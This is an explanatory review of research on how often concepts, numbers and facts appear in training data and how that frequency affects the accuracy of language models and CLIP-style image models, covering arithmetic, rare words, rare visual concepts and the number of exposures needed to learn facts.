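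Accuracy also varied with the frequency of the answer. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that when five models counted the words in a list, they were often most accurate when the answer was a multiple of ten. For GPT-4, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the frequency of the correct number and 0.70 with its size. Small numbers are both common and easy to count to, but this result suggests that frequency has some effect beyond that of size.

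In most of their tasks, by contrast, the rarity of the input made little or no difference. The exception was naming a public figure's date of birth, where all five models did much worse on less common names. A model can't work out a birthday from a name, so it must have learned the date as a fact. With ciphers and sorting, the models could often handle unfamiliar words as long as they knew the task.

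### Working step by step

These tests asked for an immediate answer. Models usually do better when they write out intermediate steps, and those steps make it easier to see which method they use. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) had three models decode shift ciphers one letter at a time. A model that applied the rule perfectly would score 100% at every shift. One that applied it with occasional mistakes would do worse on larger shifts, which require more counting. One that relied on memory would do best on the shifts most common in text, especially 13.

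The models showed signs of both counting and memory. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, but rose again from 20 to 25, because moving a letter 25 places back is the same as moving it one place forward. Memorising common ciphers wouldn't produce that rise. But accuracy also jumped at 13, which takes the most counting in either direction and is the most common shift online. GPT-4's accuracy was near zero on most shifts until it wrote out the steps, which raised its average across all shifts to 32%. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could carry out the procedure in some forms.

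In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on common and rare versions of five tasks, and it scored about the same on both. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. In the original study, GPT-4 had scored 76% with first letters and 3% with second letters.

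The gap between common and rare versions of a task came back on harder problems. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded messages with shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when they were ordinary sentences, but did better on 13, the more common shift, when they were unlikely strings of words. It also wrote much more hidden reasoning for rare versions of some tasks, even where its accuracy was the same. The procedure explanation predicts this. However, OpenAI has not said exactly how it trained o1, and the reasoning training may have included puzzles like these. If so, a count of web text would underestimate how much o1 had trained on them.

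That preview is now more than two years old. Today's leading models almost always get two-digit multiplications right, and can write and run a short program when the numbers are long. With so few errors, overall accuracy can differ little between common and rare numbers. If a model got 99% of Razeghi and colleagues' 5,000 multiplications right, and all 50 mistakes fell in the rarest tenth, it would still score 90% there. The gaps of 2022 were therefore a weakness of early models rather than a lasting limit. But near-perfect scores on such small numbers don't show that a model calculates, since it could have memorised 5,000 products. Accuracy on long numbers and unfamiliar tasks is a better test.

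### Which documents help a model calculate?

Another way to distinguish recall from procedure is to find out which training documents a model's answer depends on. Removing each document in turn and retraining the model would show this directly, but it would take far too much computation. Researchers instead use influence functions, which estimate from the model's parameters how much the probability of an answer would change if a document had more or less weight in training.

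Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each model. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations. They ranked 5 million passages of training text by estimated influence on each answer.

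The 500 most influential passages contained the answer for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain passages that gave the result of an intermediate step, but they were not among the most influential, so missing answers do not fully explain the low figures.

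For mathematics questions, the influential passages were often worked examples with different numbers, or formulas and code for the same kind of problem. A passage that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, even though the numbers differed. Most factual questions did not share influential passages, because a document about Mount Everest doesn't help a model recall when a library opened.

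This is good evidence that models can learn a procedure from examples and apply it to new numbers. But Ruis and colleagues chose kinds of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, so their results do little to explain why GPT-J failed on rarer numbers. They searched only 2.5 billion tokens of training text, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside that sample. The researchers think this is unlikely because the influential passages they found were clearly relevant.

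If models learn procedures this way, how often "23" appears in a corpus is a poor measure of how much the corpus helps them learn multiplication. A better count would include every passage that demonstrates the method, whatever numbers it uses. Even that count could miss useful training data, because *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn better from language, code and mathematics if they first train on abstract, structured data with no real-world meaning.

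Training a model on a problem in one form may also do little to help it solve the same problem in another. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, gave models problems about the shortest time needed to finish a job when some steps can happen at once. They wrote each problem in plain language, as a graph and as computer code. Further training on graphs or code alone did not reliably help the models solve the plain-language versions, although the calculation was the same.

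They also compared two predictors of which test problems a 1.5-billion-parameter model would solve: the number of similar problems it had learned, and how closely the best matches resembled the test problem. For plain-language problems, success correlated at 0.18 with the number of similar problems and 0.24 with the closeness of the best matches. Both correlations are weak, and the experiment concerned training after pretraining, so it is only indirect evidence about frequency in a corpus. But it suggests that a useful count of training examples would need to weight each one by how closely it resembles the task.

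### From familiar names to correct comparisons

The study by Chan and colleagues tracks, over the course of training, how well language models judge which of two countries, films, people or other entities ranks higher on some measure, such as area or year of birth. For example, France appears 211.5 million times in the OLMo-2 corpus and Brazil only 67.3 million times, but Brazil's area is about 15 times larger. A model that picks the more familiar name will get this comparison wrong.

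The study's small models had 163 million parameters and trained on 1.1 billion tokens of text, including practice sentences comparing two countries. At each checkpoint, the researchers used three pieces of information to predict which country the model would choose: which one it had seen more often so far, which one came first in the question, and which one was really larger. They then removed each piece in turn. If the predictions got much worse, the model's answers must have been closely tied to that piece.

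When practice sentences made up 0.1% of the text, the models went through three phases. At first they tended to choose the country mentioned more often, a tendency that peaked at step 200 and faded by step 1,000. Next they tended to choose a country by its position in the question. From about step 2,500, their answers increasingly followed the countries' true areas.

With ten times as much practice, the models skipped the middle phase and began to follow the true areas within the first 1,000 steps. With a tenth as much, or none, they kept choosing by position until the end of training. The early frequency phase was almost identical in all four cases. The critical density for this task therefore lies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the text, but four amounts are too few to tell how sharp the threshold is.

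A model whose answers follow the true areas could have memorised many of the comparisons instead of comparing the areas. At roughly 20 tokens a sentence, 0.1% of the text is about 55,000 practice sentences, while the 215 countries and territories in the study form only about 23,000 pairs. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that memorisation is possible and test for it separately.

To test whether frequency caused the early phase, they also trained models on text that mentioned all the countries about equally often. The frequency phase became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they balanced the practice sentences too. The models also learned the correct comparison sooner. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but choosing text that mentions every country equally also changes the topics it covers, which could account for some of the effect.

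Chan and colleagues found the same order in the much larger OLMo-2 models, which were not trained on specially written practice sentences. At the earliest checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor of its answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task. Nine versions asked for the smaller value, where choosing the more common name is usually wrong, and frequency was the best predictor in eight of them. So the result does not just reflect early knowledge of the right answers.

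When comparing countries by area, the 32-billion-parameter model began to follow the true values after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never did. Natural text evidently contained enough examples for the larger models to learn this but not for the smaller ones, so the critical density for a skill depends on model size as well as on the corpus. But no one varied the training text of these models, so these results don't establish that frequency caused the early phase at this scale.

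Even after learning the comparison, the small models were more accurate when the correct country was also the more common one. A model can therefore combine recall and procedure, following the true values most of the time while still favouring familiar names.

### Grammar with rare words

A similar test of grammar varies the frequency of words instead of numbers. BLiMP, a standard test of English grammar, consists of sentence pairs such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds all 67 types of pair with common, rare and very rare words. The very rare words appear about 16 to 160 times per billion words in general English.

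The rare words made the sentences much less probable but hardly changed which of the two a model rated more probable. Across seven models, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between common and very rare words. Memorized word combinations can't explain this, because in the sentences with very rare words, 86% of the word pairs the researchers checked, such as a verb and its object, never appear together in a large corpus of American English.

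Accuracy fell much more when the answer depended on a fact about a particular word. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. When the researchers asked models directly whether such sentences were acceptable, average accuracy on one set of passives fell 15 points from 91%. Accuracy on agreement between a noun and its verb, which usually shows in the word endings, held steady or improved. The models could apply a general rule to rare words, but often lacked the facts about those words that some rules require.

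Some of the sentences with very rare words were also hard for people. Three native speakers judged a sample of 720 pairs. On the types of pairs where models had done worse with rarer words, the share that the speakers could not decide rose from 16% with common words to 33% with very rare ones, often because they did not know a word. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three speakers had chosen the intended sentence, the models' decline on these types shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2.

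## How does a visual concept's frequency affect whether an image model recognises it?

Image models trained on captioned pictures do better on common concepts than on rare ones, much as language models do on factual questions. Most of the evidence comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and from versions that other groups trained on public data.

A CLIP-style model has two parts. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. At each training step, the model receives a batch of pictures and their captions. Training adjusts both parts so that each picture's embedding is more similar to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, the probability that the model gives to the right caption is

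exp(*s*(*i*, *i*)/*T*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)/*T*),

where *T* controls how strongly the model favours the closest match. Training raises this probability, and also the probability of finding the right picture for each caption.

The trained model can sort pictures into classes that nobody specified in advance. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish" and "a photo of a shark", and the model picks the caption that best matches the picture. Researchers call this "zero-shot" recognition because the model has not trained on labelled examples from the test. But its pretraining corpus may contain thousands of captioned pictures of goldfish.

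### Counting concepts

Udandarao and colleagues asked how much zero-shot performance depends on those earlier examples. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets: 17 for classification, 2 for retrieval (finding the picture that matches a caption, or the reverse) and 8 for generating images. They used the class names from the classification tests and the nouns from the captions and prompts in the others, so "A man is wearing a hat" gave "man" and "hat". For their main results they used the matched count, in which caption and tagger agree. They set a strict threshold for the tagger to avoid false matches, accepting that it would miss some pictures.

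They tested 24 models that generate images from text and ten CLIP models trained on four public datasets of about 3, 12, 15 and 400 million image-text pairs. Average performance rose roughly log-linearly with a concept's frequency across the models, datasets and tasks. The table shows average classification accuracy for four models of the same design, ViT-B/16, each trained on a different dataset.

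| Dataset | 1–10 matching pairs | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

Between the first column and the last, accuracy rose by about 6 to 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in frequency. The LAION-400M model scored 51.8% on concepts for which the researchers found no matching pairs. Either the strict count missed many pictures, or the model could recognise some unfamiliar things from their names and from pictures of related things.

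The main measure for image generators was an automatic score of how attractive a picture looks, which is weak evidence that the picture shows the right thing. Existing human ratings gave less consistent trends, so Udandarao and colleagues ran a small study. Six volunteers compared reference photographs of 360 public figures with portraits made by Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The portraits were more accurate for people whose names appeared more often in the captions, and this trend was also log-linear.

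### What "exponential data" means

The "exponential data" in the study's title refers to the cost of accuracy. On a log-linear trend,

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*n*),

where *n* is the number of examples of a concept, *b* is the number of points gained with each tenfold increase, and *a* sets the starting level. Gaining a further Δ points means multiplying *n* by 10^(Δ/*b*). Equal gains in accuracy therefore need equal multiplications of the data, not equal additions.

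Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 8 and that a model recognises a concept 40% of the time after 100 examples. Reaching 48% takes another 900 examples, reaching 56% takes 9,000 more, and reaching 64% takes 90,000 more. To reach 80%, the model would need 10 million examples in total. Doubling the number of examples adds about 2.4 points at any stage. The line must flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

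### Similar pictures, synthetic pictures and bad captions

Common concepts are more likely to appear in training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, and this resemblance might explain the higher accuracy. To check, Udandarao and colleagues started with a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, about 200 million image-text pairs, and examined a model trained without the 50 million pairs most similar to test pictures. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear trend remained. The removal targeted pictures similar to those in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, so this control is less convincing for the other test sets.

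The trend also appeared in a model trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million computer-generated pictures and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts. Concept frequencies in the four web datasets are strongly correlated, at 0.63 to 0.97, so if things that are rare on the web also happened to be hard to recognise, every web dataset would show the same trend. A different mix of concepts should weaken a trend that arose this way. However, image generators often draw rare things badly, so the synthetic pictures of some concepts may have been poor as well as few.

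Captions that don't match their pictures could also distort the counts. A mismatched pair does little to teach a model what the named thing looks like, so a raw caption count overstates the number of useful examples. Mismatches were most common in YFCC-15M, whose captions come from users of the photo site Flickr and often describe the occasion rather than what is in the picture. The researchers checked 200 pairs from each dataset by hand and found mismatches in 7% to 40.5% of them, close to the automatic estimates. The log-linear trend held when they counted captions alone or pictures alone, so it does not depend on how they handled mismatches.

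### A test made of rare things

Udandarao and colleagues then built Let It Wag!, a test set of about 130,000 pictures covering 290 of the least frequent concepts, including eggnog, the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. They searched only for pictures from after January 2023, to limit overlap with the models' training data, and checked the labels by hand.

All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on Let It Wag!, a test set of rare concepts, than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for stronger models. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 37.9% on Let It Wag!. The best model, which had nearly a billion parameters and was trained on a heavily filtered dataset, scored 83.4% and 71.9%.

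The rare set should be easier because it has only 290 classes to choose from, compared with ImageNet's 1,000. But many of those classes are bird species or aircraft models that differ only in small details, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

### Would a larger dataset follow the same line?

The log-linear trend compares different concepts within one dataset. Concepts that appear ten times as often score 6 to 10 points higher, but making the whole dataset ten times larger would not necessarily add the same amount to every concept's score. A larger dataset also gives the model more pictures of everything else, which may help it recognise a concept even if it sees no more examples of that concept.

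Figures from Udandarao and colleagues allow a rough test, shown in the table below. The forecast is the smaller dataset's gain per tenfold increase multiplied by the logarithm of the growth in dataset size. The last column gives the actual gain on ImageNet for ViT-B/16 models.

| Change of dataset | Growth in size | Forecast gain (points) | Actual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M to CC-12M | about 4 times | 5 | 20 |
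| CC-12M to LAION-400M | about 33 times | 16 | 30 |
| LAION-400M to LAION-2B | about 5 times | 4 | 3 |

The line greatly underestimated the benefit of enlarging the smaller datasets, but came close for the largest. The comparison is crude, because the forecasts average over 17 test sets and the datasets differ in quality as well as size. Still, the LAION-400M model did better on concepts with 1 to 10 matching pairs (52.1%) than the CC-3M model did on concepts with 1,000 to 10,000 (39.2%). A concept's own count can't explain that difference. "Exponential data" therefore fairly describes how common and rare concepts differ within a dataset, but it doesn't reliably predict how much enlarging a small dataset would help.

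*The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* reports accuracy for models of one design trained on LAION-400M and on the larger LAION-2B. With the larger dataset, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 61.0% on the rarest fifth of ImageNet classes and from 64.8% to 68.0% on the rest. Rare classes thus gained nearly twice as many points, whereas a single straight line implies that rare and common concepts should gain equally when a dataset grows. The pattern was similar across nine test sets.

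### Averages, hard classes and ambiguous names

In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured how the frequency of each ImageNet class correlated with its accuracy in 41 CLIP models. The correlation was weak, and it was weaker in models trained on more data. When they averaged classes within frequency bins, rare classes still did worse, but accuracy varied widely within each bin.

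A low caption count doesn't guarantee that a model will fail to recognise a class. Wen and colleagues found 29 ImageNet classes that appeared fewer than ten times in the captions of YFCC-15M. A model trained on that dataset recognised 12 of them at least half the time, and scored 100% on one that appeared three times. It averaged about 48% over the 29 classes, whereas the YFCC-15M models that Udandarao and colleagues tested scored 32% to 38% on ImageNet as a whole. The caption search may have missed some examples of the rare classes.

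Wen and colleagues trace part of this robustness to how CLIP is trained. A conventional classifier compares each picture with every class, so common classes compete with rare ones at every step. CLIP compares a picture only with the captions in its batch, which leaves out many of the common classes. When the researchers made a conventional classifier choose from a random subset of classes at each step, it became less biased towards common classes.

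They also suggest that many remaining errors come from classes that are hard or badly defined. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and more data would not reliably separate them. In models trained on at least 400 million pairs, most low-accuracy classes were easy to tell apart from all but a few similar classes.

Some kinds of concept are also harder to learn than others. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that the word "black" occurs in 3.2% of captions in LAION, while expressions of time that could teach a model temporal reasoning occur in about 0.2%. In a dataset of 400 million pairs, 0.2% would still be 800,000 examples. That may be plenty for a colour but far too few for a relation in time, because black shoes and a black horse share a visible colour, while "before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes that look nothing alike.

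Accuracy dipped for some of the most frequent concepts in CC-3M and CC-12M. Udandarao and colleagues found that many of these concepts had names with several meanings, such as "watch", "fly" and "bridge", or very broad names, such as "dog" in a test that also covers individual breeds. A high count for such a name doesn't mean that the model has seen many examples of the thing being tested.

Sometimes a model can recognise a thing, but not by the name used in the test, so the failure depends on how frequent the word is rather than the thing. Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most common synonym in the training captions, so "cash machine" became "ATM", which is about ten times more frequent in LAION. Without any retraining, accuracy on a test of flower species rose from 68.0% to 76.6%, and the average over eight test sets rose from 62.6% to 66.0%. Rare names also caused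 errors in image generators. One drew an apple with thorns when the prompt was "thorn apple", which is a flower, but drew the plant correctly when the prompt used its more common name, "datura".

### Changing the frequencies

The best way to answer the objection about difficulty is to change how often a model sees rare things and test it on the same pictures. Liang, Liu and colleagues did this in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026). They sorted training pictures into 50,000 clusters of similar images, some with over a million pictures and others with fewer than a thousand. They then drew from each cluster in proportion to *c*^α, where *c* is its size. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary random sampling, and setting it to 0 draws equally from every cluster. They chose 0.2, so a cluster a thousand times larger than another supplies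 only about four times as many examples.

In short training runs, accuracy on Let It Wag! was 5.1% with α set to 2, which exaggerates the imbalance. Accuracy was 13.4% with α at 1 and 20.2% with α at 0.2, but slightly lower, at 19.5%, with complete equality. In a longer run on a filtered dataset, rebalancing raised accuracy on the rare concepts from 36.2% to 46.5% and on ImageNet from 66.2% to 69.2%, with the same number of training examples.

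The test classes were equally hard before and after, so difficulty can't explain these gains. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that frequency matters than any comparison between common and rare concepts. It still doesn't isolate the effect of a single concept's count, because drawing less from large clusters also removes many near-identical pictures.

Rebalancing can improve accuracy on some concepts while reducing it on others. Compared with a fixed random sample, Liang and colleagues' method raised accuracy on bird species from 50.7% to 65.2% but lowered it on car models from 83.7% to 74.7%, perhaps because it drew fewer pictures of cars. Rebalancing is also limited by how few pictures exist of some concepts. Parashar and colleagues note that the developers of MetaCLIP, another CLIP-style model, capped each of 500,000 search terms at 20,000 pairs, but more than half the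 terms had fewer than 50. Sampling can repeat those few pictures but can't add variety. Synthetic pictures could in principle do so, but the model trained on SynthCI-30M scored 9.2% on Let It Wag!, less than the 11.5% of a similar model trained on 12 million real pairs.

### Familiar things in new combinations

Combinations of objects vastly outnumber objects, so a model that needed many examples of every combination would need an impractical amount of data. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested whether CLIP can do without such examples. From two standard retrieval tests, they selected the items whose objects had all appeared in the training data, but never all together in one image-text pair.

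CLIP found the right picture for a caption about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones, and did only slightly worse at finding the right caption for a picture. The frequencies of the separate objects predicted its success. Wiedemer and colleagues combined these frequencies using the geometric mean, (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)^(1/*n*), so an object with 100 examples and another with 10,000 have a combined frequency of 1,000. Success rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the combined frequency, and flattened only where models were already close to perfect.

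Counts of single objects can therefore predict performance on scenes that weren't in the training data, which is useful for forecasting. But the study covers only objects. A model can often find a picture of a dog and a bicycle by checking for each separately, but that method can't distinguish a red cube on a blue ball from a blue cube on a red ball. Also, in scenes with three or more objects, some of the pairs may have appeared together in training.

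Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that an object is harder to recognise when it is pictured with something it rarely appears with in captions. They measured how much more often two words share a caption than chance would predict, using log[*p*(*a*, *b*)/(*p*(*a*)*p*(*b*))], which removes the effect of each word's own frequency. They generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with something else. CLIP was 14 points less accurate on the 5% of pictures with the least usual pairings than on the 5% with the most usual. The gap barely shrank with model size, from 14.8 points in the smallest of four models to 13.4 in the largest.

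An image generator might draw odd pairings badly, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other things onto real ImageNet photographs, where the gap was 10 points. The two studies are compatible, because a model can generally handle new combinations and still do worse when an object's surroundings are misleading. Together they suggest that single-object counts predict much, but not all, of a model's performance on a scene.

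### Has the dependence weakened?

Among CLIP-style models, the accuracy gap between common and rare concepts has narrowed as datasets and models have grown. In the figures from Udandarao and colleagues, a tenfold increase in frequency went with a rise in accuracy of 9 to 10 points in the models trained on CC-3M and CC-12M, but only about 6 in the one trained on LAION-400M. Larger models trained on LAION-400M were more accurate at every frequency, but the gap stayed about the same. This suggests that the gap narrowed mainly because of the larger dataset rather than model size, although three models are too few to be sure. Part of the narrowing may also come from common concepts approaching the highest score that the test labels allow.

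Chatbots that can interpret pictures may have the same problem, because many of them use a CLIP-style model to process images. Qu and Xie found that LLaVA-1.5, an open chatbot of this kind, answered questions about pictures more accurately when the things mentioned often appeared together in captions. Parashar and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, failed to recognise a night snake, one of the rarest ImageNet classes in LAION.

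Recent models still have trouble with many concepts. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) tested 37 models on two sets of concepts, the second chosen to be harder, and none reached 80% on the first or 60% on the second. But the paper used a model rather than counts of training pictures to choose the harder set, so the scores can't show how much of the difficulty comes from rarity. Measuring that in the leading models would require counts from their private training data.

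## How many times must a model see a fact before it learns it?

Estimates range from a single exposure to several thousand, depending on what counts as learning, how large the model is, what else is in the corpus, and how the exposures are worded and spaced. Testing a finished model shows only which facts it knows at the end of training, so researchers have tested successive checkpoints of open models. They have also inserted invented facts into the training text and tracked whether models learned and retained them.

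### Thresholds for whole relations

Merullo and colleagues used 25 factual relations, such as country and capital or musician and instrument, covering about 10,000 names. For two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they counted each pair's occurrences batch by batch and compared eight checkpoints, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. They had no record of the batches for GPT-J, so they instead counted the documents in the Pile that contained both terms.

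They then tested how simply each model gets from a subject to its answer. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", each of its layers represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. Let *s* be the list for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and *o* the list from which the model finally predicts "trumpet". Many layers of complicated computation lie between the two, but for some relations a single formula approximates all of it:

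*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*,

where the matrix *W* and the list *b* are the same for every musician. Such a relation has a linear representation. Merullo and colleagues estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples of each relation, by measuring how *o* responds to small changes in *s*. To check the result, they used it to edit the model. If the formula is right, it shows how to change *s* so that the model answers "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of these edits that work is the relation's causality score.

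Causality correlated at 0.82 with the logarithm of a relation's average co-occurrence count, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for answer frequency alone. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once relations passed about 1,100 co-occurrences in GPT-J, 2,000 in OLMo-7B and 4,400 in OLMo-1B. The paper's abstract swaps the GPT-J and OLMo-7B figures. Relations that passed the threshold in the first 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the training run, very likely had a linear representation by then. The number of exposures seemed to matter more than the length of training.

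These thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't measure how many exposures any one fact needs. Suppose a relation has ten pairs, one of which appears together 19,100 times and the others 100 times each. The average is 2,000, which reaches OLMo-7B's threshold even though nine of the ten facts are fairly rare.

A model can also answer correctly without a linear representation. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when the prompt included five solved examples, although its causality score was only 44%. A star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times on average. Such cases were exceptions, since causality and accuracy in the finished models differed by 11 percentage points or less on average.

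Merullo and colleagues also trained a statistical program to estimate how often an answer such as "The Beatles" appears in a model's training text, using measurements of the model's linear representations. They trained it on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J, with no information about GPT-J's training corpus, the Pile. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a version that used only GPT-J's accuracy and confidence, and 31% for always guessing the average frequency. When the program was trained on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, it came within a factor of ten 49% of the time, compared with 41% for guessing the average. It was barely better than guessing the average at estimating how often two names appear together.

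Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in the Pile. The program estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother. The method could give a rough idea of what a private corpus covers, but it could not give a usable count for a single fact.

### One model in twelve languages

Liu and colleagues followed single facts instead of whole relations, testing OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in twelve languages at more than a hundred checkpoints. Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely rose over the next 1.5 trillion. The correlation between log frequency and the probability of recall was weak at 41 billion tokens but had reached 0.95 by 125 billion.

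English accuracy did not keep rising after that point, even though the number of exposures to a typical fact grew about eightfold, so a fixed number of exposures does not seem to be enough. Most of the facts were evidently common enough for the model to learn early. The model may have missed the rest for other reasons, such as the wording of the question.

The frequency cut-offs that best separated recalled facts from the others also differed enormously between languages.

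| Language | Best cut-off (shared documents) | Facts classified correctly | Facts recalled despite falling below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

The model did not always need 3,485 exposures to recall an Arabic fact. That was the best cut-off for Arabic, but it misclassified about 200 facts, nearly all of which the model recalled with fewer exposures. In English the errors went the other way. The model got about 200 facts above the cut-off wrong, so exceeding it did not guarantee recall.

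Liu and colleagues attribute many of the recalled rare facts to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. These facts often concerned continents or religions, which have few possible answers, so some may have been lucky guesses. But the model's internal representations of questions about rare facts were closer to those of the English versions when it answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly, which supports transfer. Seeing a fact in one language can apparently help a model recall it in another, so a count in Arabic alone may understate the model's exposure.

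### Planting invented facts

Researchers who write the facts themselves can control exactly how many times a model sees each one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They measured in bits how much the models stored. Picking out one university from 300 takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, and all of a person's details come to about 47 bits.

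In one study, GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At those rates, a model with 100 million parameters could store facts about roughly 4 million people after 1,000 exposures, or 2 million after 100. These figures describe how much the whole model can hold, so they don't mean that each fact needs 1,000 exposures.

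Models learned far less from the same number of exposures when the facts were mixed with junk text. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven junk tokens for every useful one, a model that saw each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful material than it did without the junk. Even after 1,000 exposures among junk, it stored 1.3 times less than after 100 exposures without junk. Marking the start of every useful passage with a special token, much as a web address might identify an encyclopedia, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold.

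*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a full learning curve for invented facts planted in the training text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

The paper suggests that studies of real corpora find slower learning partly because they count documents that name an entity without stating the fact. Kandpal and colleagues checked matching documents by hand and found that about a third contained enough information to answer the question. At that rate, GPT-J's threshold of 1,100 co-occurrences would include about 370 statements of the fact, near the point where the learning curve for invented facts begins to flatten. The agreement may be a coincidence, given how different the two measurements are.

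*The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models become able to recall a fact and to recognise it at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes. A multiple-choice test and an open question would therefore give different estimates of how many exposures a model needs to learn the same fact.

### Gains and losses

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a single exposure in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They continued training partly trained OLMo models on the usual text, adding passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, to some batches. The models saw some passages once and others ten times, 100 steps apart, either in identical wording or paraphrased each time.

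Each exposure immediately raised the probability that the model gave to the right words, and much of the gain then faded. The researchers measured what was left after *t* more steps as

*R*(*t*) = (ℓ(*t*) − ℓ₀) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀),

where ℓ(*t*) is the logarithm of that probability, ℓ₀ its value before the first exposure, and ℓ₁ its peak after the last one. *R* is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model has lost everything it gained. The gains were largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for conclusions that required combining several sentences.

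On this account, a model learns a fact only if new gains arrive faster than old ones fade. As a simplified example, suppose each exposure adds one unit of knowledge, and a share *q* of the total survives until the next exposure. After *n* exposures the model holds (1 − *q*ⁿ)/(1 − *q*) units, which cannot exceed 1/(1 − *q*). For a common fact, with short gaps between exposures, *q* might be 0.9 and the limit 10 units, while for a rare fact *q* might be 0.5 and the limit 2. If a correct answer requires 3 units, the model learns the common fact after four exposures but never learns the rare one.

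Chang and colleagues found that forgetting follows a power law instead of removing a fixed fraction at each step, so real figures would differ. But they explain models' poor performance on rare facts in a similar way. If that explanation is right, a fact's share of the corpus matters more than its raw count, because the share determines the gaps between exposures.

For whole relations, however, OLMo-7B formed linear representations at roughly the same average co-occurrence count despite large differences in how densely the examples appeared. A relation that reached an average of 2,000 co-occurrences within 41 billion tokens was about 50 times denser in the text than one that took 2 trillion tokens. One possible reason is that all the facts in a relation share the same linear formula, so examples of some facts can maintain it while the model forgets others.

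Forgetting also makes it hard to say when a model has learned something. *LensLapse* (2026) traces the answer "Tokyo" through 38 checkpoints of one model. "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, but it was the top prediction at only 10 checkpoints. Its probability fell to 3.0% at step 32,000 and recovered to 8.2% by step 143,000. The model learned the answer at step 8,000 if learning means getting it right once, but much later if the answer has to persist.

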